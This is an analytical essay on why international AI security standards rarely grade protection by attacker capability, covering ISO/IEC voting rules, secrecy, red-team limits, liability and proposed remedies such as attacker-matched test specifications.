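A standard with a wide scope can still discuss attackers. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a guide to managing security risk, is written for all organisations. The Australian and New Zealand edition, *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (Standards Australia, 2024), lists "Risk sources and desired end state" among the headings in its practical guidance. A risk source can be an attacker, and the desired end state is presumably what the attacker wants to achieve. The wide scope only prevents a committee from requiring every organisation to plan for the same attacker. The committee could still define a scale of attacker levels and let each organisation choose one.

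A committee could also propose a separate standard for frontier developers. Under the 2026 edition of the *Directives, Part 1*, ISO/IEC's rules for developing standards, two-thirds of a committee's voting members must support any new project. At least five of them (four in small committees) must also nominate experts to work on it. Few countries have frontier developers, so finding five with suitable experts might be difficult. However, a committee can ask to proceed with fewer when only a handful of countries have the knowledge.

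### How ISO and IEC agree on a text

Another explanation is that international committees need broad agreement. Each country has one national standards body, and those that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. A project normally goes through these stages:

1. The participating members vote on the proposal, usually over 12 weeks.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies appoint most of the experts, who then act in a personal capacity.
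3. The committee's members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the working group revises it until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus.
4. All national bodies vote on the resulting enquiry draft over 12 weeks.
5. They vote on a final draft over six weeks, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

Consensus here means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but ISO/IEC say the opposition is not a veto. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote can be enough for the draft to advance.

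A draft passes the votes in stages 4 and 5 if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote, blocking the draft takes at least 11 negative votes. One country therefore cannot block a text, even with a few allies.

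Opposition to a draft standard can also fade. Quality Digest, a trade publication, reports that ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents, failed a vote that ended in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed, with 75% of the participating members in favour and 14% of all votes negative.

### Whether members would accept text about states

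National standards bodies do not seem to have voted on whether a standard should name states as attackers, so any explanation is an inference. The closest evidence is a dispute over Simon and Speck, two encryption methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2013 for use on small, cheap processors.

iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* relays a Reuters report from 2017, when ISO was considering whether to approve them. Experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. After three years of closed meetings, the agency dropped all but the strongest versions. ISO still rejected both methods in April 2018, as the cryptographer Schneier reported in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018). Schneier doubted that either contained a backdoor. Distrust of one state's intelligence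 agency can evidently shape an ISO standard even when outside specialists see no clear sign of sabotage.

Slides from a 2019 conference of IACR, the international association of cryptology researchers, list the United States, Russia and China among the countries that regularly take part in ISO's work on encryption. If a draft named one of these countries as a likely attacker, that country's experts could object at every stage. ISO and IEC also allow appeals against a draft that could damage their reputation, and an accused country could plausibly use that rule.

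A draft standard that named particular countries as attackers would almost certainly fail. An accused country would need allies to vote the draft down, but it would probably find them, because other countries would gain little from an accusation in a technical document and some would worry about being named in the next edition.

Members of a standards body would be much more likely to agree on a text about an attacker with the resources of a state if it did not name the attacker. The top level of IEC 62443 already describes a very capable attacker without mentioning states. The need for consensus is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of attacker levels in AI standards.

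### What governments and large firms keep secret

The organisations that know most about capable attackers publish little of what they know. Gekker and colleagues want standards writers to draw on intelligence from government agencies and large companies, which see attacks that most researchers never see.

An ISO/IEC committee would struggle to use that intelligence. Its drafts circulate to members in many countries, and ISO/IEC say their procedures protect openness and transparency, among other principles. A British expert who knew how a Russian service had broken into a company could hardly explain it to a working group with Russian members. The committee might have to take a government's word even for who was responsible. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government usually manages to identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to produce proof that the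 public will believe.

Secrecy makes attacker profiles less accurate and harder for outsiders to check, but those from RAND and the US Department of Energy show that a profile can be useful without classified details.

### Slow standards and fast-changing attackers

ISO27001security estimates that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare, agree and release. ISO/IEC 27090 took just over four. The standard comment and voting periods total 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), excluding the time to write and revise the text. ISO/IEC cancel projects that have not reached the final vote after 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year. A published first edition may go unchanged for five years, although the committee can revise it sooner.

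AI changes what a given attacker can do much faster than that. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and the best models solved more than 75% by late 2025. Models have improved since. These figures measure programming, not break-ins, but attackers also write a lot of code. An attacker whom a committee described in early 2024 as "one person with modest programming skills" would have been far more dangerous by the end of 2025.

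*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same difficulty for laws on frontier AI. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper for regulators to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and moving towards rules over time.

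Their argument is a weak objection to attacker profiles. A requirement to resist a stated attacker lets the developer change its defences as attacks change, so in that respect it works more like a principle than a rule. The description of the attacker is the part most likely to become outdated. Committees could make it last longer by describing what the attacker can achieve, such as finding unknown flaws in common software, instead of how many skilled people the attacker employs.

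### Confirming a control and testing its strength

An auditor can check fairly quickly whether two people approved each export of a model's weights, but finding out whether a criminal group could bypass that rule requires testers as skilled at attack as the group.

Red teams, which test defences by attacking them, are expensive. Gekker and colleagues say that companies often give them too few resources or too little freedom, or fail to make sure that anyone fixes the problems they find. Commercial red teams can imitate persistent criminals (RAND's OC3 class) and some of the more capable institutions in OC4, but none can fully imitate the best-resourced states in OC5.

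Even a good test provides limited evidence. Suppose a red team makes ten independent attempts to reach the weights and every one fails. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a success rate of about one in four, and at that rate a state that can keep trying would be likely to succeed.

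The need for verifiable requirements is probably the best of the seven explanations. ISO/IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and "The developer shall resist a state intelligence service" would not qualify. Common Criteria laboratories can test against a stated attacker because they examine one version of a defined product. An AI developer's staff, suppliers and software change constantly, so its defences next month may differ from those a red team tested.

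### Cost and liability

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI developers face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. They call for public investment in measures that a company could not justify commercially. If a standard required every developer to resist such attackers, many developers would have to ignore it or stop developing advanced models.

The companies that would bear these costs can also influence the text. Writing a standard requires experts' time and travel, and according to the slides from IACR, the time and resources required limit who takes part. Large companies can afford to send people more easily than small firms or charities can. Presumably, some of these large companies would oppose an expensive compulsory minimum but have less reason to oppose optional levels.

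Liability could also make companies wary of requirements that name an attacker, although this is inferred from incentives, not documented. Suppose a standard required hospitals to resist organised criminals, and a criminal group then stole patient records. The patients' lawyers could cite the standard as evidence that the hospital should have prevented the theft. The hospital could defend its controls more easily if the standard required only "appropriate" ones.

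But naming an attacker in the standard could also help the hospital in court. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the records, the hospital could point out that the standard did not require it to stop one. A careful organisation might therefore prefer a clear limit, so fear of liability is not obviously a reason to keep the wording vague.

### Attackers who adapt

Standards writers may also worry that protection designed for one attacker will fail against another, or against the same attacker using a new method. A hospital that expects criminals to encrypt its files and demand a ransom might keep good backups. The criminals could respond by copying patient notes and threatening to publish them, which backups would not prevent. An angry employee might leak the notes without asking for money.

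Gekker and colleagues point out that states, criminals, terrorists and politically motivated hackers have different aims and constraints, so the same new tool can cause very different harm depending on who has it.

Requirements based on one narrow attacker profile can miss other attackers. A committee could instead require protection against several attackers, including at least one insider. Guidance arranged by type of attack can also leave gaps, because attackers invent new types.

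### How experts ranked standards

*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, calls directly for attacker profiles in AI standards. Researchers from RAND and Irregular invited 30 experts to initial interviews and spoke to five. They then held a workshop with 14 people, of whom seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants rated the importance of possible projects, seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing work. For each of 68 projects, the team calculated:

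cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Setting AI security standards ranks seventh in the published list of the most cost-effective priorities but eighth in the underlying scores. The difference arises because the list omits protocols for auditing AI companies, which scored second but also appear in a separate list of the most important priorities.

The exact rank means little because one different rating could have changed it. The team converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Assuming all 14 participants rated standards, one more 5 in place of a 4 would have raised the average importance from 32.5 to about 38.9 and the cost-effectiveness score from 0.54 to about 0.65, level with the fifth-ranked priority. One more 4 in place of a 5 would have lowered the score to about 0.43,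 and standards would have dropped out of the top ten.

The participants ranked only the general idea of technical standards. The specialists who wrote up that priority afterwards added the call for attacker profiles. They also want measurable requirements, such as how quickly monitoring detects an attack and how often it raises false alarms.

Several authors have a commercial interest in the recommendations. They disclose that Irregular could gain from the recommendations on standards, audits and red-teaming. Two of Irregular's three authors co-founded the company and own shares in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND showed the disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to look for bias.

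These interests are a reason for caution about how highly the study ranks testing and standards. They matter less for claims that outsiders can check, such as the statement that no commercial red team can fully imitate the strongest states. That statement is also unlikely to help a company sell red-teaming.

### The case for generic controls

The best argument for generic controls is that the same measures stop many attackers, while organisations often guess wrongly about who will attack them. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack is an example. Gekker and colleagues attribute its worldwide effects to a combination of factors, including a leaked hacking capability, North Korea's aims, the computer systems of Britain's National Health Service and the growth of Bitcoin. A British hospital that drew up an attacker profile in 2016 would probably not have included North Korea. But Microsoft had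 released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack, so a hospital that installed updates promptly would have been protected against that flaw without having to predict the attacker.

WannaCry also shows that capabilities can spread. Once a hacking tool leaks, attackers who could not have developed it can use it, and profiles based on their earlier abilities become wrong. A rule to install updates promptly needs no revision when this happens.

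Generic controls still require assumptions about attackers. If a control says to install updates "promptly", someone has to decide how soon that is. A hospital that allows two weeks is assuming that attackers will usually take longer than that to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI helps attackers do it in a day, the hospital needs to change its deadline, and it is more likely to notice this if it wrote the assumption down. The unreliability of attacker profiles is a better reason to review them often and leave a margin for error than to do without them.

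The argument for generic controls is also stronger for the hospital than for the frontier developer, which has to plan for attackers those controls will not stop.

### Which conditions AI lacks

Common Criteria and IEC 62443 both grade attackers, and their committees overcame most of these obstacles. Both standards are international, apply to many kinds of organisation and have lasted for years. Several conditions made the grading workable, and they hold for some AI security problems more than others. Guarding the file that holds a model's weights is quite similar to guarding the secret key in a smartcard, but making a model resist malicious inputs is a different kind of problem.

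| Condition | Guarding the weights | Resisting malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits to what needs protection | Mostly met: a file, the machines that hold it and the people with access | Not met: a language model accepts almost any text |
| Slow change | Partly met: secure storage can stay the same when the model changes | Not met: each new model may behave differently |
| A shared catalogue of attacks | Partly met: RAND lists 38 types | Partly met: the main types have names, but new variants keep appearing |
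| An agreed way to score effort | Partly met: RAND has expert estimates, but no committee has adopted them | Not met for language models |
| Testers as skilled as the attacker | Met for criminals, not for leading states | Partly met: many attacks take little skill, but testers cannot try every input |

A standard that grades protection by attacker is more realistic for a model's weights than for its behaviour. It would be easier still to write one for a single device, such as the "secure weight module" that Gekker and colleagues propose, which is similar to the tamper-resistant devices at RAND level 5. The module would only hold the weights and run the model, so engineers could examine it much more thoroughly than an ordinary computer.

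FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware, would be a starting point, but it was not explicitly designed to withstand attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that physical protection against them would take 18 months to four years to develop. Even a perfect device would not stop someone from using the model's answers to train a similar model.

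### Proposed remedies

Sharing government intelligence with AI developers would help them plan for realistic attackers. Participants at the workshop described by Gekker and colleagues rated it second in importance, almost level with a national strategy to deter attacks, but it scored only 0.14 for cost-effectiveness, well below the score for standards. Intelligence sharing would also do little for international committees, whose members cannot share secrets with one another. A government could instead publish a generic attacker profile based on its intelligence, which a committee could use.

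Committees could deal with the problem of speed by putting attacker profiles in a part of the standard that is easier to update. ISO/IEC already have a procedure for standards in the form of databases, whose entries can change one at a time. With the usual time limits, a change takes about 28 weeks:

- four weeks to prepare it
- eight weeks for comments
- four weeks to revise it
- six weeks for a vote
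- four weeks to report the result
- two weeks to publish it

That is still slow compared with progress in AI, but it takes much less than three years. The committee first has to set up the database through the longer procedure, and the change then has to pass the same two-part vote as a final draft. Certificates would also have to state which version of the profiles the auditor used, or buyers could not compare them.

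A committee with an urgent need can also publish a "Publicly Available Specification", which takes a single eight-week ballot and a simple majority of the participating members voting. The specification lasts for at most six years. It can contain requirements, and it can be an existing document from another organisation. In principle, a committee could therefore adopt RAND's levels or a later version of the SL5 draft standard, if the publisher agreed. That would avoid years of drafting, though members might still object to a text written largely by Americans.

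Optional levels would solve the scope problem and much of the cost problem, since a sole trader could choose the lowest level. Gekker and colleagues suggest standards that state what each of RAND's higher levels requires, when it applies and how to verify it. A developer could still choose too low a level, but customers and regulators could see its choice and insist on a higher one.

Even with levels, someone still has to check that the protection works, so test specifications matched to attackers are probably the most useful remedy. Gekker and colleagues' published list ranks them second for cost-effectiveness. A specification would determine the red team's size, expertise, budget and time, and whether it may use malware or deceive staff. It would also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, and require a second test afterwards.

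No red team can match the strongest states, so the specification would give the testers a head start, which might include an employee's login, entry to the building, full details of the system and the kind of network access a state could gain through an unknown flaw. This would test how far an intruder could get from there, but not how easily a state could obtain the login.

Such a specification would also fit ISO/IEC's rule on objective requirements. An auditor can verify that eight testers with stated qualifications had an engineer's login for 12 weeks and that the developer fixed what they found, but not that the developer would withstand an attack by a state. The main danger is that a developer will choose lenient testers. Gekker and colleagues propose approving red teams in advance and rewarding them for finding flaws. They also suggest that governments run some tests themselves, using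 what they know about real attackers.

The hospital could use a much smaller version of the same idea. It could give one outside tester a doctor's login for a week and ask them to try to copy the patient notes and to get a false statement into a summary. If the tester managed either, the hospital would know what to fix first.
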